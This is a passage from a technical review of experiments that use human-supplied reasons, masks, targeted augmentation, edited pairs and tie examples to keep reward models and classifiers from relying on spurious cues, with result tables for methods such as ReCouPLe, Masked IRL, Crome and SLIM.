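None of these terms specifies what "larger" looks like. The language model has learned only from text, and the network that represents trajectories must learn it from the comparisons. With only one task, in which the larger cube was always red, the network could encode redness along ψ and satisfy every term. The experiments resolve this ambiguity by using several tasks with the same reason. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick or pull it, and blue when it has to be placed or pushed. Encoding redness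 along ψ would then favour the wrong cube in half of the tasks. A model trained on all the tasks without reasons can avoid this conflict more easily, because each task has its own θ and can use colour differently.

The reason in ReCouPLe thus mainly conveys that the same feature decides every task, which is close to what an invariance penalty requires across environments. The experiments accordingly test a cue that varies, and they don't show whether ReCouPLe could exclude a constant one. A relevance mask could exclude a constant cue because the mask refers to a specific input, whereas the model has to learn during training how a sentence relates to the cubes.

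### Results with the colours swapped

In the first tests, the reward model received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. After training on picking alone without reasons, its picking accuracy with swapped colours was 0.54. Adding the placing task without reasons raised this to 0.60, and the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 0.82. For placing, the corresponding figures were 0.83, 0.82 and 0.94.

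Camera images made the problem harder. The table shows accuracy with swapped colours, averaged over three training runs. When reasons are a side task, the model also learns to score the preferred trajectory higher in the direction of the reason, but the rest of the reward can still account for the choice.

| Training | Pick (2 tasks) | Push (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
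|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone, no reasons | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.053 |
| Tasks pooled, no reasons | 0.167 | 0.673 | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
| Reasons as a side task | 0.290 | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.707 | 0.987 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 0.433 | 0.927 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

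With two tasks, reasons raised accuracy on picking from 0.167 to 0.707, while pooling alone did not improve it. With four tasks, pooling alone raised it to 0.533, and adding reasons raised it to 0.960. Averaged over all four tasks, accuracy was 0.32 for separate models, 0.71 with pooling alone, and 0.985 with the strict version of ReCouPLe. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from variation between tasks rather than from the reasons.

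With numerical inputs and four tasks, the reasons improved accuracy very little. Average accuracy was 0.86 for the pooled model and 0.88 for the strict version. On pulling, the strict version scored 0.860, below both the pooled model (0.907) and the model that used reasons as a side task (0.913). On picking, it still beat the pooled model, 0.773 to 0.707, but did worse than it had with only two tasks. ReCouPLe's advantage is therefore clearest when the inputs are images, or when there are few tasks and pooling alone helps little.

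Most of ReCouPLe's effect came from preventing other features from explaining the choice. When Hwang and colleagues removed the penalty on the orthogonal part in the two-task test with numerical inputs, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73, close to the pooled model's 0.71 without reasons.

The method worked without a reason for every comparison. In the same two-task test, the strict version still reached 0.783 accuracy on picking when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, and its accuracy on placing didn't fall. With reasons, 200 comparisons per task gave 0.733 on picking, more than the pooled model achieved with 2,000. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases per task, including some that mentioned the colour, such as "red cube is larger", accuracy on picking rose slightly, to 0.867.

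In another image test, the cue was the background colour, and a program chose among several reasons. A robot had to push a puck to a goal, directly in one task and past a wall in the other. Preferred trajectories had a blue background in the first task and a grey one in the second. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the pooled model's accuracy was 0.367 and 0.227, compared with 0.793 and 0.900 for the looser version of ReCouPLe. The strict version did less well here, at 0.713 and 0.760. Users therefore have to judge which version suits their data. Test data with the training colours would give them little help, because all the methods tend to do well on it.

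More accurate reward models also led to better policies. In the cube tasks, policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than policies trained on the alternatives when the colours were swapped. In a separate set of tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy on new data and the resulting policy's success was 0.92.

### Masks from a language model

Masked IRL uses instructions that accompany demonstrations, such as "Stay away from the laptop", rather than the reasons for preferences that ReCouPLe uses. Hwang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o each instruction and a description of the robot's 19 inputs, which record the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of the laptop, the table and a person. GPT-4o marked each input as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop instruction, only the positions of the gripper and the laptop are relevant.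 Training then applies the noise penalty from the box example to the inputs marked irrelevant.

For the main test, the researchers defined simulated preferences over five features, including the distance to each object and the tilt of a coffee mug. For each feature, a simulated person could want more of it, want less of it or ignore it, which gives 242 different preferences. They trained the model on 40 of these, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and measured how often it ranked two new trajectories correctly.

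A model that received the instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. The experiment had no planted cue, and the harmful correlations were those that arise by chance in a small number of demonstrations. The result therefore shows that masks reduce the amount of data needed, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method would work with a strong cue that later reversed.

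This soft penalty tolerated mistakes in the masks better than a hard mask, which sets irrelevant inputs to zero. Both helped when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks, the hard version performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, but the soft version still outperformed the model without masks.

Hwang and colleagues also measured the masks' precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs marked as relevant that really are relevant, so low precision leaves correlated cues available to the reward model. Recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask keeps, so a mask with low recall excludes some of what the person cares about.

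| Instructions given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept every relevant input, but about a fifth of the inputs it kept were unnecessary. With ambiguous instructions, which left out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table"), nearly half of the inputs it kept were unnecessary, and it missed 9% of the relevant ones. These figures come from six simple preferences, each about a single object. The masks could be worse for a preference that involves four or five features.

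To clarify a vague instruction, a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm stayed unusually high above the table, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". The clarified instructions were right 76.4% of the time. As the results table shows, clarification made the masks much more precise but slightly lowered recall, presumably because a wrong guess excludes the object the person meant. On new preferences, soft masks based on clarified instructions performed best, and their success rate in ranking trajectories was 21.4% higher than that of the unmasked model with vague instructions.

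The clarification draws on the demonstration, so it can inherit the demonstration's ambiguity. If a path happens to avoid both the table and the laptop, the prompt tells GPT-5 to return an instruction for each. A person who cared only about the laptop would then get a reward model trained to avoid both.

For a test on a real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then used the learned rewards to choose trajectories for new preferences, without further training, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best trajectory available. GPT-4o's masks reduced this shortfall by 44.8% compared with the unmasked model, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%. Masked IRL's rewards also changed less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant inputs, but this is weaker evidence because the method trains for almost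 exactly this property.

### What people supplied

Much of the feature information in these experiments did not come from people. In ReCouPLe's tests, programs used the true reward to generate both the preferences and the reasons, so the reasons never omitted a relevant feature or cited an irrelevant one. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain. In Masked IRL, the main preferences and demonstrations were simulated. The two experts on the real robot supplied movements, but they followed preferences the researchers had assigned. Two other studies from 2026 relied more on human input, and their results are less clear.

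In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected human choices and reasons for 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives. The reasons were tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained the reward model to predict these reasons as a side task. They then added the learned reward to a hand-written one with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 and trained a policy to reach a goal without collisions. They also tried a smoothness penalty, which uses no reasons and discourages large or abruptly changing rewards. Three judges compared the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the policy's success rate and the share of comparisons in which the judges preferred its drives, both in per cent.

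| Reward model trained on | Success (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Judges (0.1) | Judges (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| Preferences and smoothness penalty | 75.0 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| All three | 78.3 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 80.0 |

Reasons helped a good deal compared with preferences alone, but the smoothness penalty did at least as well in every column without asking people for anything extra. Adding reasons to the penalty gave mixed results. A smoothness penalty also produced much of the improvement in Ovinnikov and colleagues' walking robots. Nayak and colleagues did not plant a cue, so their experiment can't show whether reasons would protect the reward model better than smoothness if a correlation reversed. Their method also lets features other than the stated reason influence the reward, as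 does the side-task version in the cube tests, which was clearly weaker than ReCouPLe on images.

In the other study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for the information it lacks. The method builds on the observation that people tend to keep a feature steady across demonstrations when they are paying attention to it. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it or may have been busy keeping the mug upright. The robot tells the person it is uncertain about this distance and asks for new demonstrations. Training then relies mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for all others.

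In a test with a real robot arm, twelve people gave new demonstrations after receiving no guidance, watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or being told which feature it was uncertain about. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when people were told the feature, but worsened by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot.

Most of this difference came from how training weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. So the main benefit of naming the feature was that the learner knew what the new demonstrations were about. It could not safely assume this in the other conditions, and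 people who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

Naming the feature made no significant difference to the participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it to the other two options. The participants all knew from the start which four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. In ordinary use, the robot would have to identify the uncertain feature from the demonstrations, and a constant cue could mislead it. If the laptop stood at the far edge of the table in every demonstration, the arm's distance from the laptop might hardly vary. The method would then probably treat this distance as something the person had controlled deliberately, so the robot would not ask about it.

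## Experiments with data augmentation

People can use data augmentation to build their knowledge of which features matter into a learner's training examples, instead of telling the learner directly. Real transformations rarely change only the correlated cue, so researchers need experiments to measure how much they help.

### How much to randomise

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, sort features by whether they differ between environments and whether they help predict the label in all of them. In one of their examples, each environment is an automatic camera that photographs wild animals, and the model has to name the species in pictures from new cameras.

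| | Similar at every camera | Differs from camera to camera |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to identify the species | The animal itself | The habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Does not help | Which way the animal faces | Background details, such as the number of trees |

*Generic augmentation*, such as flipping the picture, changes only the direction the animal faces. *Domain-invariant augmentation* ("domain" is another word for environment) randomises everything that differs between cameras, including the habitat. *Targeted augmentation* randomises background details but keeps the habitat.

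Habitat is, strictly speaking, a correlated cue, since an animal's species doesn't depend on where it is. Gao and colleagues keep it because wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala, and because many photographs are too dark or blurred to identify the species from the animal alone. Keeping habitat is sensible for cameras in the wild, but it would be a mistake for photographs taken in a zoo.

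Background details are unrelated to the species across all possible cameras. With few cameras, some details coincide with certain species by chance and become misleading, and taking more photographs with the same cameras doesn't fix this. Gao and colleagues analyse this problem in a linear model with unlimited data from each environment. They measure excess error, the error beyond that of the best possible linear model.

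Domain-invariant augmentation has the same excess error however many environments there are, because it discards the useful features along with the cues. If that error is scaled to 1, ordinary training with D environments and p features that differ between them has an average excess error of at least 1 − D/p when D is smaller than p, and generic augmentation does no better. Targeted augmentation leaves only the useful features to learn, and its excess error falls roughly as (log D)/D. In the paper's simulations, 5 of the features that differ between environments are useful and 500 are not, so p is 505. With 200 environments, the formulas give an excess error of at least 0.60 for ordinary training and at most 0.06 for targeted augmentation.

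### Wildlife, tumours and birdsong

Gao and colleagues tested one targeted augmentation on each of three real datasets. They compared it with alternatives that included several generic augmentations and invariance methods such as IRM. The table shows results in new environments. The tumour scores are accuracy in per cent, and the scores for the other two datasets are macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight.

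| Task | Training environments | Best alternative | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in photographs | 243 cameras | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | 3 hospitals | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Naming birds in recordings | 9 microphones | 31.8 | 37.8 |

For the wildlife photographs, a program cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty picture from a camera that has also recorded that species. This requires an outline of every animal, a set of empty pictures and a record of which species each camera has recorded. Detection software supplied the outlines. The species record is only a rough guide to habitat, but it seems to be good enough, since pasting animals only within the same country gave almost the same score (36.7).

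Laboratories dye tissue slides before photographing them, and the shade varies from hospital to hospital. In the training data, shade was also correlated with the presence of a tumour. The augmentation separates each image into the contributions of the different dyes, varies these at random and recombines them. It requires a published table of dye colours and the knowledge that shade is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but no extra labels for individual images. Of the three transformations, this one needed the least annotation and produced the largest gain. Hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are, which affects the shape of the cells. Randomising everything that differs between hospitals would therefore damage cell shape, the feature the model is meant to use.

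For birdsong, a program copies each call onto a bird-free recording from the same region, then varies the simulated microphone volume. Experts had already marked each call's time and pitch, and the researchers knew the region of every microphone. Insect noise and other regional sounds stay in the background because they help show which birds are likely.

Two of these transformations worked less well when they randomised too broadly. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera scored 34.7, compared with 36.5 for the targeted version, and mixing birdsong across regions scored 33.7, compared with 37.8. Both broader versions still beat ordinary training, which scored 30.2 on the animal images and 27.8 on the birdsong. On new recordings from the training microphones, the broader birdsong version did as well as the targeted one (76.0 and 75.6), so a test on only those microphones would have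 missed the loss.

In all three cases, the researchers studied how the data differed between environments and then chose what to alter. Targeted augmentation helped less when the starting model was stronger. With CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, the gain over training on the original images was 2.0 points on wildlife and 1.1 on tumours.

### Pairs edited by people

The transformations above preserve the label. To create *counterfactually augmented data*, a person instead changes as little of a text as possible so that a different label becomes correct. The edit alters an intended feature, and the rest of the text now appears with both labels, without anyone having to name a cue.

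Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such data often works less well than expected. One of their examples describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza, which implies the statement that two children are eating something. An editor can make the statement contradict the description by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number of children is the same under both labels, and a model trained on these pairs learns to ignore the number.

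In a small linear model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals m × y plus noise, where m is the feature's strength. Editing an example flips its label, moves the edited feature to the value typical of the new label, and leaves the other features unchanged. An unedited feature averages m times the label in the original examples and −m times the label in the edited ones. These cancel in the combined data, so the feature is uncorrelated with the label and the best linear model gives it a weight of zero. This removes the correlated cues, which is the goal, but it also removes every intended feature that the editors didn't change.

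If the editors change all the intended features, training produces the ideal model, which uses all of them and no cues. If they change only a few, the edited data can make the model worse. One example has four intended features, each with m = 0.5, and a cue with m = 1, all with a noise variance of 1. On test data where the cue no longer predicts the label, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is 0.17 without edited data and 0.30 if the editors always change the same one of the four features.

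Joshi and He tested this on sentence pairs that crowd workers had edited for an earlier study. They used linguistic rules to sort the edits into six types. The workers had mostly replaced phrases (2,760 examples) or single words (1,568), and had seldom changed a number or quantity (344) or a negation (200). Joshi and He trained the language model RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, half originals and half their edited versions, and compared this with training on 1,400 unedited examples. The columns of the table show accuracy in per cent on test sets made with each type of edit.

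| Training data | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word edits or insertions helped most on tests of the same type. On quantities and negations, which the workers had rarely changed, models trained on any of the three edited sets did worse than models trained on unedited data. Insertions did the most harm, lowering accuracy on negations by 14 points. Phrase edits did less harm, probably because they cover many different changes.

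The harm was smaller on a set of yes/no questions, where only 683 of the 9,427 training examples belonged to edited pairs. Word edits improved accuracy on every type of test, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantities, while negation edits lowered it by two or three points on word and phrase tests. The many ordinary examples presumably kept the unedited features correlated with the label.

A greater variety of edits helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Collecting more edits alone did not help for long. On a different collection of sentence pairs, edited data beat unedited data only up to about 2,000 examples. Edited data also lost its advantage with a better pretrained model. On the same collection, BERT reached 60.2% accuracy with edited data and 59.7% with unedited data, but RoBERTa reached 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data.

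The workers' edits also strengthened the link between negation words and contradictions, which is one of the natural cues in Dranker and colleagues' experiments. On sentences that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% after training on unedited data to 55.7% after training on edited data. Joshi and He also cite a finding that editing an example costs about as much as creating a new one, so beyond a few thousand examples, the money may be better spent on new ones.

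### Attributes chosen by a language model

A language model can write many edited pairs and work through a list of features instead of making the easiest edit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train reward models for language-model answers. Its method, Crome, has four steps.

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, lists five attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance.
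2. For one attribute at a time, it improves a weak answer or worsens a good one, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. The better version becomes the preferred one.
3. A program puts pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and training uses those on which it is unsure or wrong.

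Neither answer in step 3 addresses the unrelated question, so the reward model has no good reason to prefer one. If it still does, it is probably reacting to something like length or style. For a reward difference Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) is the Bradley-Terry probability. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls them together. In this method, Gemini chooses the intended features, and nobody lists the cues.

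The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. The first figure in each cell is for a model that reads both answers together, and the second is for a Bradley-Terry model that scores them separately. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that adds answers written for other questions. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models, and reWordBench repeats it with changes that should not affect which answer is chosen, such as paraphrases or extra spaces.

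| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 / 79.1 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 87.8 / 85.5 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 / 69.3 | 74.7 / 73.1 | 87.1 / 84.1 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6 / 58.9 | 71.1 / 69.2 | 72.3 / 65.8 |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0 / 61.5 | 64.7 / 65.7 | 72.7 / 69.8 |
| New data like the training data | 74.6 / 74.6 | 75.2 / 74.8 | 74.0 / 74.0 |

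Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety. On difficult chat questions, the Bradley-Terry version did worse than RRM, as did both versions built on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data fell slightly, so choosing a model by that accuracy would again have meant choosing a less robust one.

Part of Crome's lead may come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good, which RRM doesn't use. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B, the first version averaged 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. It still did better than RRM, and they take this as evidence for the method itself. But Gemma-3-27B is also larger than the model they trained, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of a larger model's knowledge.

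Rewriting an answer to change one attribute often changes others. A clearer answer may also be longer, and a reward model trained on the original and the rewrite could learn to prefer length. Crome counters this by also pairing the two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. However, a reward model could satisfy both labels by rewarding length only in answers that are on topic. Srivastava and colleagues prove, for an idealised setting, that the amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of cues. They assume that changing an intended attribute never changes a cue, so the proof doesn't cover cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

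They also tried ties that keep the original question and change the style. In one version, Gemini paraphrased an answer. In another, it rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content but kept the worse answer's style. All versions with ties did better than a version without any. The unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average, and the content-matched rewrites gave the best reWordBench average. Such rewrites can change the content along with the wording, and the tie label then trains the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

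Crome requires a lot of computation. The rewriting step produced about ten times as much data as the original 60,000 comparisons, and the filtered training set was still about 3.5 times the original size. Crome verifies the rewrites, but the filter in step 4 may disproportionately keep any mislabelled pairs that remain, because an ordinary reward model's predictions will tend to differ from wrong labels.

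Without rewriting the preference data, Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the question from the answer, and treat a large error as a sign that the answer has strayed from the question. The error was lower for original answers than for stylistic rewrites 87.7% of the time. Using it as an extra signal in reward-model training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the error did not distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and it can be large for a safe refusal. Training therefore ignores the signal when it contradicts the human choice too strongly. Training the decoder also required three generated answers for each of 20,000 prompts.

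### Choosing which ties to use

A tie can also target a known cue directly. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) defines a tie as two answers of equal quality that differ only in a cue. Moya and other colleagues found in an earlier study that adding such ties to the training data makes a model rely less on the cue. The new method chooses the most useful ties from an existing pool, so training needs fewer of them.

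The researchers use direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward depends on how much more probable training has made it. When two tied answers differ in implicit reward by m, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2). This is 0 when the rewards are equal, so such a tie has no effect on training. It rises to 0.10 when m is 0.2 and 0.96 when m is 4.

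This suggests a simple rule: train a model on the original comparisons, measure its reward gap on every tie, and add the ties with the largest gaps to the training data for a new model. Moya and colleagues also tested a second rule, which takes more computation and estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on the cue. They prove that the second rule picks the best set of ties for small corrections in a simplified model. Among rules that use only the gaps, the simple rule is the best on average if the differences in the cues follow a suitable Gaussian distribution. The two rules usually performed about equally well in the experiments.

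The researchers deliberately added the cues to the data. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant details, such as floor number and lobby size, usually looked more appealing for the better hotel. To make a tie, a program copied all seven details from another hotel. In the other task, the safer of two answers usually contained more blue-diamond emojis, and the program made a tie by deleting them. The test data reversed both patterns. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test data after training on 5,000 comparisons plus ties.

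| Ties added | Hotels, Llama-3.2-1B | Emojis, Llama-3.2-1B | Hotels, Qwen3-4B | Emojis, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6 | 59.3 | 27.2 | 63.4 |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1 | 68.4 | 62.6 | 71.1 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3 | 75.5 | about 82 | about 80 |

Without ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel data was 30.5% for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen. Selection thus recovered much of the benefit of the full pool with a quarter of the ties, although the Qwen figures come from a single run. On data like the training data, the full pool did not lower Llama's accuracy in the hotel task, but accuracy in the emoji task fell from 96.1% to 92.6%.

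The timing of the ties also mattered. When the researchers added all 2,000 to a Llama model already trained on the hotel comparisons, accuracy on the reversed data improved a great deal but reached only 80.2%, and the model still responded to the irrelevant details. Its mean squared reward gap between hotels of equal quality was 27.4 before the ties and 32.8 afterwards, compared with 0.48 for a model trained with the ties from the start. With only 100 ties, however, continuing from the trained model gave higher accuracy than training with them from the start.

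These tests are an ideal case for the selection rule because the program changes the cue exactly and leaves quality alone. Shortening a real answer to remove a length cue might also delete something useful. The model would then have good reason to give the original a much higher reward, and because the rule favors large reward gaps, it would tend to select these faulty ties. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how to make useful ones when nobody knows the cue. They also note that their theory does not cover RRM's ties between answers written for other questions. Such answers usually differ in intended features too, so training on them can weaken the model's use of those features. The same objection applies to Crome's ties, which can be made without naming the cue but are not guaranteed to change only the cue.

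## Comparisons on the same data and under natural shifts

Most of the experiments so far compare one method with ordinary training (ERM). A smaller group of studies compares human feature information with a rival method on the same data, or tests it on new data that nobody altered to break a particular cue. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns image and text classifiers rather than reward models.

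### Masks against group labels

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, compared several ways of using masks that mark the irrelevant pixels in each training image. One was the slope penalty of Ross and colleagues. Heo and colleagues confirmed on a problem with only two inputs that the penalty can miss a model's use of a cue between the training points. Strong smoothing of the whole model prevents this but can also weaken the model's use of intended features.

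The alternative is to alter the masked pixels during training and still require the model to give the right answer. The alterations can be random, or a program can search for the one that most worsens the model's prediction on each image. Random alterations work less well when there are many irrelevant inputs. Suppose the intended feature equals the answer plus noise with a variance of 1/10, while D irrelevant inputs each equal the answer exactly. If training adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to every irrelevant input, the fitted linear model gives the intended feature a weight of 10/(10 + D), which is one half with 10 irrelevant inputs and one tenth with 90. The weight falls because the added noise cancels out when the model averages many copies of the cue. Half of an image can easily be irrelevant, so Heo and colleagues also combined the worst-case search with the slope penalty.

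The comparison method was GroupDRO, which uses a group label for each image instead of a mask and concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. The table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The digits appeared next to a coloured block that indicated the label. The leaves were healthy or diseased, and the background in the laboratory photographs was a cue. In the skin photographs, many harmless cases had coloured patches.

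| Training | Digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| GroupDRO | 64.1 / 28.1 | 74.2 / 58.0 | 66.6 / 58.5 |
| Masks, slope penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Masks, random alterations | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Masks, worst-case alterations | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Masks, worst-case and slope | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |

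Heo and colleagues used a fourth dataset of about 600 ordinary photographs in six classes to measure average accuracy and how strongly each model relied on the relevant part of the image. They did not report worst-group accuracy or test GroupDRO on this dataset. Average accuracy was 96.4% with ERM, 94.6% with the combined method and 88.3% with the slope penalty. The model trained with the combined method relied most on the relevant part.

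Heo and colleagues call the comparison unfair to GroupDRO because a mask for every image gives much more information than a group label. A mask shows which pixels to ignore, while a group label only shows which images belong together. For the digits and the leaves, the groups behind the worst-group figures were the classes, so if GroupDRO trained on those same groups, it had no information about the coloured block or the background. The skin lesion comparison is fairer because its groups depended on both the diagnosis and the presence of a patch, and the combined method still led by nine points in worst-group accuracy. Unlike mask-based methods, GroupDRO also needs training images that break the correlation.

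On the skin data, the masks also led the classifier to miss more cancers, which worst-group accuracy does not show. ERM classified 79.6% of the cancerous lesions correctly but only 55.9% of the harmless ones without a patch, presumably because it treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. The combined method classified 70.4% and 69.6% correctly, and the slope penalty alone reduced accuracy on cancerous lesions to 63.2%. The masks made accuracy on the two groups more equal, but a clinic might consider a missed cancer the worse error.

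### Yes-or-no answers on a few images

Drawing a mask for every image takes a lot of work. In *SLIM*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024) ask people only whether a classifier attends to the right part of an image, and only for a small sample of images.

1. An ordinary classifier makes its predictions, and a program draws a heatmap of the regions that influenced each one.
2. The program groups images with similar features and heatmaps. A person sees the most typical image of each group and answers yes or no.
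3. An algorithm extends these answers to similar images and discards those where the classifier probably looked at the wrong thing.
4. For the remaining images, the heatmap separates the object from its surroundings. The program then selects a small training set in which similar objects appear in varied surroundings.

The person has to recognise the intended feature but doesn't have to name the cue. On Waterbirds, where most birds appear against a matching land or water background, the method needed 120 answers, or 2.5% of the training images. Crowd workers in a separate test averaged 4.5 seconds per image, so 120 answers would take about nine minutes. On CelebA, a much larger set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender, 200 answers covered 0.12% of the training images.

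The table gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second, in per cent. EIIL, which infers environments from an ordinary model's behaviour, needs no labels for the cue in the training data.

| Method | Extra labels for training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.3 / 62.6 | 94.9 / 47.7 | 79.0 / 56.7 |
| EIIL | None | 94.2 / 83.5 | 85.7 / 81.7 | 86.4 / 72.3 |
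| GroupDRO | Cue label on every image | 92.6 / 89.9 | 93.9 / 88.9 | 80.5 / 66.8 |
| SLIM | Yes or no on 0.12% to 2.5% | 91.7 / 89.1 | 90.1 / 89.4 | 88.5 / 79.1 |

SLIM's worst-group accuracy was close to GroupDRO's on the first two datasets and much higher on the third, with a small fraction of the labelling. But its result depends on the size of the selected training set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% when the selected set was a tenth of the original size, but 82.4% at 5% and 82.3% at 12%. The table uses the best setting, which would be hard to find without labels for the cue. Increasing the number of answers from 60 to 120 raised accuracy from 78.2% to 89.1%, but 180 answers raised it only to 89.3%.

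The method can also miss cues such as colour and lighting, as Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, because heatmaps show which part of an image a classifier uses but not which properties of that part. In the box example, a heatmap centred on the box would look right whether the model was using size or redness.

### How strong the ordinary baseline is

The gap between a new method and ERM depends partly on how carefully the researchers trained the ERM model. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran many existing methods under common conditions in one software package, SpuCo. On Waterbirds, basic ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%, and ERM with data augmentation had 74.9%. The best ERM version reached 80.1%, close to EIIL's 83.5%. Joshi and colleagues attribute the poor ERM results in earlier studies to training without augmentation and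 early stopping.

This stronger baseline still used human labels, because Joshi and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation data was highest, and measuring that requires someone to label the cue in those images. They also tuned the other methods' settings on that data. GroupDRO reached 85.7% in their runs, four points below the figure that Xuan and colleagues list for the same method and dataset, so a lead of two or three points between methods from different studies is little evidence that one is better.

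All of these Waterbirds results started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly initialised networks. GroupDRO then reached 50.7% and EIIL 45.5%, where guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. Even training on equal numbers of examples from every group gave only about 51%. The pretrained network had probably already learned what different birds look like, so the methods only had to make it rely more on those features. A reward model for an unfamiliar task may not have learned such features.

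Joshi and colleagues built a harder test that doesn't need pretraining, using a dataset of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds appeared on land or water and the dogs indoors or outdoors, with 20 images showing a class on its usual background for each one that didn't. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ERM, 12.9% with EIIL and 36.7% with GroupDRO. Balancing the groups and using augmentation raised it to 49.1%, but average accuracy fell to 59.9%, from 84.6% with ERM. Methods that had labels for the cue did much better here than methods that had to infer the groups, although none did well.

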